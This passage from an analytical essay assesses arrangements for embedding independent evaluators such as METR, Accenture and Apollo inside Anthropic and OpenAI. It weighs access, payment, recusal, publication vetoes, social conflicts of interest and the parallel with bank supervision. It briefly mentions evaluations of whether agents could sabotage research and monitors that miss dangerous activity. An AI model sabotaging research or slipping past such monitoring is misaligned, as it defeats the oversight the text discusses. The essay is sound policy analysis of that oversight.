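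- Serious or unresolved problems go to the board or another oversight body. In time, evaluators should take the worst cases to a government body if nobody else has dealt with them.

The last two points cover what happens after an evaluator finds a problem, which most discussion of access ignores. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitoring system misses half of the dangerous activity, and the responsible engineer promises to fix it. Without a formal procedure, the evaluator can only wait for the next report. Under these terms, a named executive has to respond, and the evaluator knows where to take the problem next if the response is poor.

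Charnock and colleagues borrow from industries with on-site inspection, such as nuclear power, banking and meat production. They suggest, for example, that evaluators use company devices so that sensitive files stay on the premises. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join one of the developer's competitors. Certain senior American bank examiners must already wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised.

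The waiting period that keeps an evaluator away from competitors protects the developer's secrets, so the developer has good reason to insist on it. The bank examiner's waiting period protects the public from an examiner who hopes for a job at the bank. A developer has little reason to ask for that kind, so evaluators will have to impose it on themselves unless a law requires it.

The proposal is weakest in its reassurances to developers, which include an exit clause that could let a company withdraw before the findings are published. If the company can also withdraw without public disclosure, as in METR's assessment of four developers, it has something close to a veto over publication.

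The paper identifies a real problem with voluntary assessments. A developer that invites evaluators in may create damaging evidence that a court could later order someone to hand over. A court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A competitor that never invited evaluators would have the advantage of having no such report, which compulsory assessments would remove.

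### The evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, which proposed its minimum conditions for outside testing in 2025, has since endorsed embedding evaluators and outlined conditions for it. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported in September on a separate letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for embedding evaluators in OpenAI and Anthropic.

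The table compares the new arrangements on publication and on the three subjects of the forum's 2025 conditions: access, payment and the recusal of people with conflicts of interest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Comparable to an employee's, with details unsettled in September | Six people inside the company for four months |
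| Payment | None, but free use of models | Anthropic funds the work | Apollo usually charges the market rate and refuses payment that depends on results |
| Recusal | METR reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest | Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold its shares | Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluation |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can redact and METR can say so | Anthropic approves reports by firms that are new to the work | OpenAI says it removes secrets but does not approve whole reports |

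METR's access terms are close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. Apollo's are harder to compare, but they cover a fixed four-month period, whereas Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment. Anthropic conceded in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Nothing suggests that Accenture earns more if Claude does well. But Anthropic decides whether to renew the work, so banning payment by results does not remove the issuer-pays problem.

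Recusal has a similar gap. It can keep an evaluator who owns OpenAI shares out of an assessment of OpenAI, but it can't resolve the conflict when the evaluator's whole firm is one of the developer's biggest customers. Accenture would have to recuse itself, and the evaluation would not take place.

### Friends, colleagues and shared assumptions

METR's weakness is its social connection to AI companies, not its funding. In a note that SE Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff.

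SE Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that, by that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. That may be too strong, because an auditing firm usually replaces the conflicted person instead of giving up the client. METR could do the same if enough of its staff have no close friends at Anthropic.

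The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, worries that evaluators and developers move in the same social circles and think alike. An evaluator who learned about AI risk from the same people as Anthropic's safety team may look for the same dangers and find the same arguments convincing. Recusal can't solve this problem, because both groups could miss the same thing even if everyone is honest.

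Kalkar and colleagues write that disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. They also fear that evaluators inside the companies will come to serve developers' needs more than the public's. For example, an embedded team might spend months testing whether agents could sabotage research without examining how a hospital should use the finished model.

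Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators in Washington over their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded AI safety. Olson (2026) finds in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust either the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

METR's critical review of Anthropic's evidence in May partly answers this concern, but it doesn't show that METR would notice an assumption that both organisations share. Using several evaluators from different backgrounds would help. Accenture's consultants may well have a different outlook from METR's, but they also have a commercial relationship that METR doesn't. A publicly funded university team might avoid both problems, if it could recruit people who understand the systems.

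Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, raises doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. Even an independent team could reach the wrong conclusion if its tests were poor. One reason to publish the evidence is that other researchers can then find mistakes.

### Guests and supervisors

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. But METR has less power than a bank supervisor. A supervisor works for the state and the bank can't remove her, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, as SE Gyges points out. METR also can't order Anthropic to delay a model.

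The evidence doesn't support SE Gyges's stronger suggestion that presenting METR as a real check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Anthropic has given METR more access than any law required, and METR found weaknesses that Anthropic then had the chance to fix. But the six embedded evaluators, despite their good access, are there only with the developer's permission, and they are too few to follow everything that a large developer does with its agents.

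If Anthropic or OpenAI broke this promise by expelling its evaluators, the public would probably hear about it, and the company might have to explain the decision to the EU AI Office.
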